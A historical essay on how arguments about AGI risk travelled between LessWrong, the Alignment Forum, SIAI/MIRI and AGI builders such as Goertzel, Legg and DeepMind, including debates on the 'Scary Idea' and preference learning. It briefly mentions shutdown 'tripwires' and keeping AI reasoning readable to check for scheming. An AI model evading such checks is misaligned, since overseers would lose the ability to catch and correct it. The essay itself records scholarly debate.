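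In *Engineering General Intelligence (the OpenCog/CogPrime book)*, a LessWrong member linked to a book by Goertzel and his colleagues on the OpenCog framework, describing the first volume as a roadmap to AGI and the second as a 700-page overview of the design. Another member asked how the work compared with the best AGI research, and then whether it was even worth trying to have this conversation on LessWrong. He wondered whether the interesting work was all proprietary, or whether people doing actual AI research had decided that the site and MIRI (formerly SIAI) weren't worth bothering with.

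Someone else couldn't see why LessWrong wouldn't be a great place to discuss AGI. A critic replied that the site had produced very little "nuts and bolts AI discussion" in about five years. Members could manage the philosophy, the critic said, but few seemed able to go through Goertzel's design and say that a known technical problem would make it fail, that it resembled something that had worked, or that one part deserved study even if the rest was junk. The critic compared most of LessWrong to people still puzzling over steam power while industry was building cars, biplanes and tanks, and didn't expect the philosophy to last long if the philosophers couldn't follow the engineering.

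His example of a good technical discussion was an AI FAQ by someone called Starglider. Another member thought Starglider was Michael Wilson, who had criticized Loosemore's proposal in detail on SL4 in 2005. If so, the FAQ that LessWrong was failing to match was written by a regular on SL4, Yudkowsky's previous forum.

The member who had defended the site was persuaded and talked of finding a better community. His critic had hoped he would study the technical details and post about them, but he declined, saying he had better ways to bring about a good Singularity than educating people on the internet.

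The complaint was somewhat exaggerated. In other discussions, members did assess OpenCog, and one dismissed it as little more than a language for storing the data of narrow AI programs. Some of its developers also posted on LessWrong, including one working on the project in Hong Kong, who argued that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and, with adequate funding, would probably take no more than 20 years. There were also personal links to industry, but these gave LessWrong's ordinary readers no practice in judging a design. A member pointed out in the OpenCog thread that Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's biggest donors, was involved in the AI company DeepMind, and that someone from Google had attended every MIRI workshop whose participants the member had checked.

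### Ideas too dangerous to post

Members may also have avoided technical talk because they were afraid of helping someone build an unsafe AI. A few did think this way. One commenter on the moratorium thought people were advertising self-improving AI too much and wanted newcomers to have to work harder to learn about it. Another considered Friendly AI too dangerous for almost anyone to think about. In a separate exchange, a member doing AGI research in private evidently thought it would be dangerous to publish. A sceptic asked how much danger publication would really add, and wrote that nobody could tell the author the work was wrong without seeing it.

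Searches have found no rule against posting ideas for more capable AI, and nobody in the OpenCog thread objected to a link to a 700-page AGI design. The critic there blamed trade secrets for part of the silence, but also complained that members didn't know the publicly available methods. As far as the messages show, lack of expertise explains more of the silence than caution does. Caution is hard to measure, though, because people who withheld ideas out of caution had good reason not to say so.

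The best-known removal on LessWrong was for a different kind of danger. In July 2010 a member called Roko argued, roughly, that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it but hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky replied that the idea was dangerous and that nobody should publish it, and he deleted the post. One member who had read it agreed that it could cause two kinds of harm, one extremely bad but very unlikely and the other milder but apparently already happening. Another thought nobody could tell whether a blog post made an unfriendly AI more or less likely, and warned that moderators could use that concern to justify almost any deletion. The post wasn't off topic, and a member who wanted others to stop reading about it assured them that the hidden comments contained no secrets about building an intelligence.

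### The Alignment Forum

By 2015 activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A full-time team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017. The next year the same team opened the AI Alignment Forum, which was close to the sister site that members had wanted in 2009 but covered AI safety rather than AGI in general. According to the EA Forum's entry on the site, it launched on 29 October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, which opened in about 2015.

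The Alignment Forum has the strictest entry rule of any forum in this history. It has about 50 to 100 members, according to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which dates from 2021 and was still up in November 2026. Only members can post and comment without review, and any member can promote other people's work to the site. A professional alignment researcher doing "really great work" may not qualify, because the administrators usually wait until several existing members are excited about a person's research. Applying makes little difference, because the team doesn't answer applications and only consults them when deciding whom to invite, as an administrator explained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*.

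Non-members of the Alignment Forum can post on LessWrong, which shares the forum's database, and their posts may be promoted to the forum. Since August 2021 they have also been able to submit work to the forum directly. *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the notice that confirms a submission, says that a decision will be made within three days and that the public can already read and comment on the piece on LessWrong.

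One post can now appear on both sites, which avoids the problem that split Hibbard's debate in 2003, when replies didn't reach one list's readers. Readers of the two sites still don't see quite the same discussion, because a non-member's comment on LessWrong appears on the forum only if someone promotes it.

The forum's founders also wanted it to help newcomers, but the results were mixed. One reader who became interested in late 2021 took the FAQ's advice literally and started with *Embedded Agency*, the first of its four recommended introductions. He found it a confusing place to begin and didn't realise there was much else to read.

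Researchers at AI companies post on these sites. The FAQ lists DeepMind and OpenAI among the organisations whose researchers belong to the forum, and one of its recommended introductions is by Rohin Shah of DeepMind. More recently, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its research strategy on LessWrong as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A question in the OpenCog thread was whether serious AI researchers considered the site beneath them, and at least those who work on safety now clearly do not. It is much less clear how many of the companies' other engineers read the forum, since it isn't a place to discuss making AI more capable for its own sake.

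### Stricter rules for newcomers from 2023

In 2009, Yudkowsky worried that talk of AI would put off a general audience. As interest in AI grew, LessWrong had the opposite problem. In April 2023, the moderator Raemon reported that many new users seemed more interested in discussing AI than in the site's standards of reasoning. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (Raemon, 2023) announced that a new user's comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and that people would need a minimum number of points to vote.

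He wanted the site to treat some questions as settled so that members could move on to harder ones "instead of endlessly rehashing" them. SL4 had banned rehashing the basics for the same reason, but the basics had grown a good deal since then. A draft notice for people whose posts had failed put the site's core readings at over half a million words, or more than 33 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Raemon thought newcomers could sometimes get by without them, but recommended them to anyone whose comments kept getting downvoted.

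Posts about AI were held to a higher standard because there were so many of them. Raemon suggested that someone whose first attempt fell short do about 16 hours of background reading, then spend four hours working on one small question before posting again. He was happy to lose people who had confused ideas and wouldn't put in the 20 hours. He admitted that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism", and said that someone who had only read Yudkowsky's recent article in *Time* could reasonably suspect LessWrong of being a doomsday cult. Such a person was welcome to say so elsewhere, but on LessWrong they had to answer the arguments.

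One commenter asked the moderators to distinguish people who repeat an old objection, such as "we can just unplug it", from people who challenge a basic assumption. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a first post, since an engineer with a good reason to doubt an assumption may open with a familiar objection.

The team made its decisions easier to check than SL4's had been. In May 2023 it announced a public section for rejected posts and comments, and in June it described automatic limits on how often some users could post. Moderators still banned people manually. When one of them, habryka, banned the long-standing commenter Said Achmiz in August 2025, he published an explanation with an estimated reading time of 30 minutes on LessWrong, and another member's response in May 2026 had an estimated reading time of 50 minutes.

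The newest rules cover how people use AI to write posts. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text and told established members not to submit such text with little or no editing. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* updated that policy in 2026. Members can now put AI-written text in a labelled block, which the site's automatic detector ignores.

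Someone who co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected in a comment on the announcement. They had written several of their most widely read posts with substantial help from a language model, followed by light to heavy editing, and they thought readers would take the label as a sign that a post was worthless. They wrote that if the rule had existed at the time, they would have broken it or published on a personal blog, perhaps with a link on LessWrong.

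## How safety arguments reached the people building AGI

By 2010, AGI builders didn't have to subscribe to a mailing list to hear that AGI might kill everyone. Goertzel read it in the comments on his own blog. In a post that October, probably *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress on OpenCog, a project his company could afford to fund only a little. Commenters wrote that they hoped the project would fail. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

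Goertzel answered on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He knew SIAI's arguments but didn't do what it wanted. He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he had been SIAI's director of research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed. SIAI and Novamente had provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008. After SIAI changed leaders and lost interest in OpenCog, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

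### Goertzel's case against the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel gave the name "the Scary Idea" to the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or close to it, is highly likely to end the human race. He complained that nobody had set out the argument in one place, so he assembled it himself from four premises he kept hearing.

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
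| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose them | Doubtful, since human values have kept changing and seem robust |
| An AGI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself extremely fast (a "hard takeoff") | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human |
| Unless the design is provably friendly, a hard takeoff will probably produce an AGI with no respect for people's right to exist | Unknown, and best estimated by experimenting with early AGIs |

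He agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, and that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he thought SIAI had shown only that disaster was possible. He worried more about nasty people using early AGIs for destruction, as he had on SL4 ten years earlier.

Someone could share most of Goertzel's doubts about the Scary Idea and still think that builders should stop. The risk is the chance of a hard takeoff from an AGI without a safety proof, multiplied by the chance that such a takeoff kills everyone. If both are 90%, the risk is 81%, which fits the Scary Idea. If both are only 30%, it is still 9%. (These numbers are invented, and Goertzel declined to give any.) A LessWrong commenter argued similarly that even a weak belief in disaster justifies drastic action when so much is at stake. Others were wary of reasoning that could turn any remote possibility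 into an emergency, though one of them noted that a 1% chance is not remote.

Goertzel replied that waiting was dangerous too. People were dying every day of diseases that an AGI might cure, and other dangerous technologies were advancing anyway. He wrote that if his opponents could accuse him of risking a Holocaust, he could accuse them of "killing my grandma". Yudkowsky had made a similar case for haste in 1999, when he expected a war fought with nanotechnology.

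Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on present-day physics, which might be wrong, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might come close to being provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power. He suspected that any practical AGI would be somewhat unpredictable.

Goertzel proposed instead to build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids, study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. This plan was more cautious than his critics allowed, since it included the option of pausing. But as Yudkowsky had pointed out to him in 2003, a weak AI may behave well only because it is weak. Goertzel's post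 didn't mention that argument.

LessWrong's readers disagreed about the post. One found it odd that Goertzel had needed to reconstruct the argument, because his version matched what the reader had seen on the site. Another thought that if nobody could link to a single well-organised statement of it, SIAI should write one at once. A third argued from ordinary programming experience that software nearly always has bugs in its untested parts, so an untested self-improving AGI would probably have bugs in the part meant to stop it killing people. Someone asked whether the machine could fix its own bugs, and was asked in return how its makers would know that it meant the same thing by "bug".

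### The argument nobody had written up

Goertzel had asked several SIAI supporters where he could find the argument laid out systematically. By his account, they told him that it was complex, that nobody had had time to write it out, and that he would understand it if he read LessWrong, and he replied that he had.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel returned to the subject between January and March 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Goertzel said that after the blog post, Michael Anissimov, a long-serving member of SIAI's staff, had promised him a rigorous version but hadn't produced it. Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, said he had the same complaint. He wished that ten years earlier Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like the philosopher David Chalmers's recent paper on the Singularity, and he thought they could have.

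This admission matters for the delay claim because it offers a different reason for slow progress. Anyone could read Yudkowsky's essays by 2012, but they were scattered across hundreds of blog posts, for reasons unrelated to any list owner's rules. An engineer could read a paper in an evening but would need far longer to read all of LessWrong.

A paper probably wouldn't have changed Goertzel's mind, however. He told Muehlhauser that his main complaint was that some of SIAI's core positions seemed "almost certainly WRONG", not that they lacked a formal argument. He suspected that SIAI had never written its argument down because the argument had huge holes. When Muehlhauser offered a new paper he had co-written on the intelligence explosion, Goertzel found it mostly agreeable and rather unoriginal. It argued that uncontrolled AI could destroy everything people value, which he already accepted,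 and left out the stronger claim he disputed.

Much of the dialogue concerned a machine whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal and doubted that a very intelligent system could hold on to it. Muehlhauser asked why the machine would give it up, since a universe of Mickey Mouses would be perfect by its own standards. Goertzel answered that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would run partly on implicit processes shaped by its surroundings. Its goals would then drift, and he strongly expected them to drift away from anything so silly. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this.

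In the second part, which ran from April to May, Muehlhauser cited a paper by Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel asked who cared what was possible in principle and proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", under which intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice. Muehlhauser said that an intelligent system makes plans to achieve its goals, and that keeping those goals intact is useful for nearly any plan.

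In 2012 Goertzel relied on drift to carry AIs away from bad goals, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier work. He had warned Yudkowsky in 2001 that drift would carry AIs from friendliness towards indifference, and in 2008 he had treated it as an unsolved engineering problem. Drift could have both effects, but only if something steers it, and he had little more than intuition about what that would be.

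Readers noticed problems on both sides. One pointed out that many people happily devote their lives to pi, which Goertzel had used as an example of a goal too simple for a superintelligence. Another thought that SIAI should stop defending the orthogonality thesis, because AI researchers could accept it in theory and then argue about what was likely in practice. This reader put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that intelligence would improve a machine's goals. Until reading Muehlhauser's interviews with researchers, a third had assumed that any group competent enough to build an AGI would be competent enough to see the danger, as programmers had with the Y2K bug.

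### Nine proposals for better odds

Goertzel was also working on safety in his own way. In February 2012 Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave up on guarantees and looked for ways to make a good outcome significantly more likely than a bad one. Their proposals cover four aspects of a project:

- **Upbringing:** build an AGI that can acquire ethical knowledge of several kinds, and teach it through rich interaction suited to its stage of development.
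- **Design:** give it a stable, hierarchical system of goals.
- **Pace:** keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved; develop AGI software and the theory of its ethics together; and do all this sooner rather than later.
- **Company:** link AGI to the collective intelligence of people on the internet, encourage people with opposing views to reach a consensus, and create a community of AGIs that support one another.

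Goertzel had made some of these proposals before, arguing for communities of compassionate AIs in 2000 and for hierarchical goals in 2002. The proposal to slow early self-improvement looks more like a response to Yudkowsky, since Goertzel had usually said that progress would be gradual anyway, and now he wanted engineers to make sure of it. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to start building AGI soon because they feared that computing infrastructure would eventually grow so much that people with little interest in ethics could build it by brute force.

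Goertzel and Pitt preferred open development to secret development, though they called this an intuition. They argued that more people would find flaws in a public design, and that secret groups can be infiltrated, taken over or betrayed by a member. But terrorists could copy a public design. Goertzel and Pitt noted that terrorists had so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print, and admitted that nobody knew how far to rely on that.

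They also thought that governments couldn't stop AGI. Before an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public that human-level AGI was near, they argued that nobody could write a workable ban, because there was no clear line between AGI and ordinary AI products. A dozen AGI experts at a recent workshop on tests for progress towards AGI had failed to agree on any. After the Sputnik moment, countries would see too much to gain from AGI to give it up, and a ban might leave the field to those least concerned with ethics. Hibbard, whom they cited as a careful advocate of regulation, had tried to avoid the problem of defining AGI in 2003 by proposing to regulate machines above a certain speed.

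Responding to similar suggestions on LessWrong, one defender of Friendly AI said that people kept proposing ideas that seemed to them to have a 40% chance of working but really had none. The defender added that Friendly AI had never meant a 100% guarantee. The two sides were therefore closer than their slogans suggested, but neither could measure a proposal's chance of working without an AGI to test it on.

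SIAI wasn't counting on AGI builders to adopt its results. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to "a random AGI project" that was about to destroy the world. If so, better contact between the lists would have helped his plan only by bringing him recruits.

Goertzel continued to disagree. In his 2010 post, he had named Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea, and a LessWrong reader had asked for a source. Goertzel (2015) responded to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he described as arguing for heavy regulation and perhaps for restricting advanced AI to a few government-approved researchers.

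### Developers who hadn't heard

The best evidence that people building AGI hadn't heard the safety arguments is a remark by Tallinn in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He said the AI developers he had talked to didn't necessarily know about the problem, and he credited SIAI with bringing it to his own attention. But he didn't say how many developers he had asked or where they worked, and "not necessarily" means some may have known.

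He named Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as one who did. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". It is unclear from the conversation whether Looks had come across the argument on a mailing list.

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He had heard SIAI's case and thought its concepts were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to whatever actually happened. Tallinn compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different, and that trying to defuse it might be the thing most likely to set it off. Tallinn replied that intelligence had already transformed the planet, so the burden of proof was on anyone who thought SIAI's work couldn't be useful.

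People at AGI conferences had also encountered questions about harm. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, participants in the 2009 conference were asked in a questionnaire how likely the first AGI able to pass the Turing test was to have a negative social impact, with separate questions for an AGI built by an open-source project, the US military and a profit-seeking company. The focus was therefore on who would own the machine, which was closer to Hibbard's and Goertzel's worries than to Yudkowsky's.

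In 2000, after Marvin Minsky's remark about a murderous problem-solving machine, Brian Atkins cited him as proof that prominent AI researchers were thinking about the danger. Yudkowsky dismissed Minsky, replying that he was still at the stage of worrying about a subgoal "stomping on" a supergoal. Minsky had therefore heard the argument from its main advocate and evidently understood at least part of it. No list rule kept the two from discussing it, but Minsky doesn't seem to have wanted to pursue it.

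### Shane Legg's route to DeepMind

Shane Legg is the clearest example of someone who already knew the safety arguments from the lists when he went to a major laboratory. He took part in the AIXI debate on the AGI list in early 2003, when Yudkowsky was warning Goertzel, Legg's former boss. That year Legg began a doctorate under Hutter in Lugano. By 2006 he was writing about how hard it would be to define friendliness formally, in work that Goertzel and Pitt later cited.

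Legg's thesis, *Machine super intelligence*, is dated 17 June 2008. Most of its stated aims concern the theory of AIXI, such as where its behaviour becomes optimal and what limits apply to versions that a computer could run. The last aim is to discuss the implications of superintelligent machines and whether the topic deserves more study. SIAI's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize. Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg* lists the safety of advanced AI and bias in financial markets among Legg's interests at the time.

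Legg had by then formed his own view of how to make AGI safe. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes his blog post from August 2009, in which he said SIAI seemed to think AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project aiming at a provably correct system could succeed. He thought relying on one project meant "almost certain failure". He preferred an organisation that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team was getting somewhere, then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

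On Halloween he gave a talk on machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the talk ended with a slide about what might happen in the early 2020s. Wood thought the slide deserved a lot of attention and filed his account under friendly AI.

Legg met Demis Hassabis that year at University College London, where both were researchers, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. According to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that SIAI hosted, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became their investor. The most prominent critic of unsafe AGI projects thus helped one of the most successful AGI companies get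 its first funding, and this contact probably sped up AGI development.

In 2011 Legg told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. Asked whether researchers should make AI provably safe before building AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. He thought some theoretical questions could be usefully addressed, but that any analysis of an AGI's dangers would be shaky until people knew how it would work.

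Much later he told TIME that he had expected human-level AI by about 2028 since reading a book by Kurzweil while he was a software engineer. The profile does not attribute his interest in safety to any mailing list. The messages of 2003 show that he was present for the argument, and his later writing shows that he took the danger seriously, but no statement of his yet found connects the two.

### The first laboratory safety teams

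Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted. Many found the idea "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. These applicants and employees heard the safety argument directly from someone building AGI, so they did not need to find SL4.

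When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders required Google to set up an AI ethics board, according to LessWrong's *Superintelligence FAQ*. They could set this condition because they owned something Google wanted. It provided for oversight but didn't yet create a research programme.

The first technical safety team is harder to date. TIME reported that Legg had led DeepMind's AGI safety team since the founding, but didn't say when anyone else joined it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) summarised who was working on the problem. It listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, each with a budget of about $1 million a year, a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research grants, and a couple of new organisations, but no company. Any team at DeepMind must have been small or little known at the time. OpenAI, the other early laboratory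 with a safety team, wasn't founded until that December.

In June 2017 the two laboratories jointly published a method for learning from human preferences. Legg and Amodei were among the six authors. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and chooses the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict such choices, and the first program learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. The reward model treats the chance that the person will prefer clip 1 as

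$$P(1\text{ over }2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores that it gives the two clips. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. If clip 1 is ahead by 2 points, the chance is about 88%. When the person's choices contradict these predictions, training adjusts the scores.

This method has much in common with Hibbard's 2004 design and its two learning processes. It also faces the objection that Yudkowsky sent to four lists in June 2006, because people's choices between clips they have seen don't determine how the reward model should score something quite unlike them. The lists may have influenced the method, since Legg was on the AGI list in the year Hibbard first posted his critique there, but the similarity doesn't prove it. Learning a goal from human feedback is also an obvious idea for anyone who can't write the goal down, and by 2017 many people had run into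 that difficulty in practice.

Fourteen years passed between the AIXI debate and the 2017 method, and Legg was involved in both. His 2009 plan explains much of the gap, since he meant to keep safety in the background until somebody had a system worth making safe.

More recent histories tend to put safety at the centre of DeepMind's story. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), Hassabis believed from the start that AGI should be "built safely and deliberately". Such accounts date from a time when safety is a respectable subject, so they need checking against what the founders wrote in 2010. For Legg, at least, the older documents agree with them. Legg also co-wrote the opening essay of the DeepMind Institute, which launched in September 2026 (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026). In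 another of the institute's first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming.

### Other explanations for late uptake

Four other causes could explain why most AI researchers came to safety late. Each makes a prediction that the delay claim doesn't.

| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Reasoned disagreement | Builders who know the arguments well carry on anyway, and can explain why |
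| No capable systems to experiment on | Interest in safety rises when the systems improve, even among people who ignored the same arguments earlier |
| Low standing of AGI | Researchers avoid AGI and its dangers together, and take up both when AGI becomes respectable |
| Absence from the lists | Most of the people who took up safety late had never subscribed, so no list rule could have affected them |

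Goertzel fits the first prediction almost perfectly. He had argued with Yudkowsky for ten years, held a post at SIAI, and could list its premises and his objections. Amodei's doubts in 2011 fit too, though he wasn't building AGI at the time. But disagreement explains these individual cases better than it explains the field. Legg heard much the same case as Goertzel, rejected SIAI's strategy, and still made safety part of his company. Exposure to the arguments evidently didn't have one predictable effect, which is a problem for both the delay claim and the view that builders would always have rejected the arguments.

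The lack of capable systems explains more of the timing. In the 2011 call, Karnofsky told Tallinn that designing safety tools then was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it departed from expected behaviour, but nobody had built an AGI that could use them. Goertzel thought OpenCog's design was perhaps half implemented in 2012. At that stage, a builder who accepted every safety argument could have done little except work on theory or stop building.

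The change of mind among leading researchers in 2023 supports this explanation. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known figures in machine learning, had thought his forecast crazy. Both then abruptly revised their own forecasts to between five and 20 years. Bengio later said that he "didn't pay much attention to the potentially catastrophic risks" until ChatGPT appeared, according to StationLM's summary of the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*. The arguments had been public for two decades by then, but the machines had changed. Bengio also said, though, that he should have seen it coming much earlier. An earlier argument from a colleague he respected might have helped.

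AGI's poor reputation is hard to separate from the lack of systems, because impressive systems improved that reputation. Legg said in 2011 that the main obstacle to work on AI risk was cultural rather than financial, and that serious study of the risk would remain fringe until people expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because the idea was so contrarian, but that by late 2012 he considered it too mainstream and too expensive. If AGI's reputation held researchers back, they would have avoided a combined list as readily as two separate ones.

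Safety also lacked status among people who already accepted AGI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that AGI researchers gave credit to anyone who had code, and some credit to anyone ready to write it once funding arrived. Anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code", he wrote, immediately fell in their estimation. This suggests that builders could ignore a safety theorist even on the same mailing list or at the same conference. However, this is Yudkowsky's own view of how he was treated, and Goertzel gave him a long hearing in 2003.

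The simplest rival explanation is that most machine-learning researchers were never on these lists. SL4 had about 200 readers in 2002. In 2023, DeepMind's internal community for people interested in AGI had around 600 members, about a quarter of the company's staff, so DeepMind employed roughly 2,400 people. Even if every SL4 reader had become an AI engineer, they would have equaled only about a twelfth of that workforce.

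LessWrong members knew that they weren't reaching these people. Around 2011 one of them, Alexander Kruel, began emailing AI experts to find out how aware they were of the risks, and posted the answers as an *Interview series on risks from AI*. A commenter on *QA with experts on risks from AI 2* feared that the questions would mainly make researchers less receptive, and suggested asking fewer and less loaded ones. One question was about the chance that a human-level AI would become massively superhuman within hours, which could seem uninformed to a researcher who had never read LessWrong. The delay claim leaves out the possibility that contact with researchers would backfire.

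Researchers could measure the divide on the lists themselves by comparing the number of replies that crossed it with the number expected by chance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of the people in the archives wrote mainly about safety, 70% wrote mainly about capability, and they replied to one another at random. About 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of replies would then be between the groups. If only 14% were, contact would be a third of what chance would produce. Repeating the count for each year would show whether contact fell after a new rule or a new list, and the same method works for citations and jointly written papers. Counting replies would miss people who read without posting and the much larger number of researchers who never joined.
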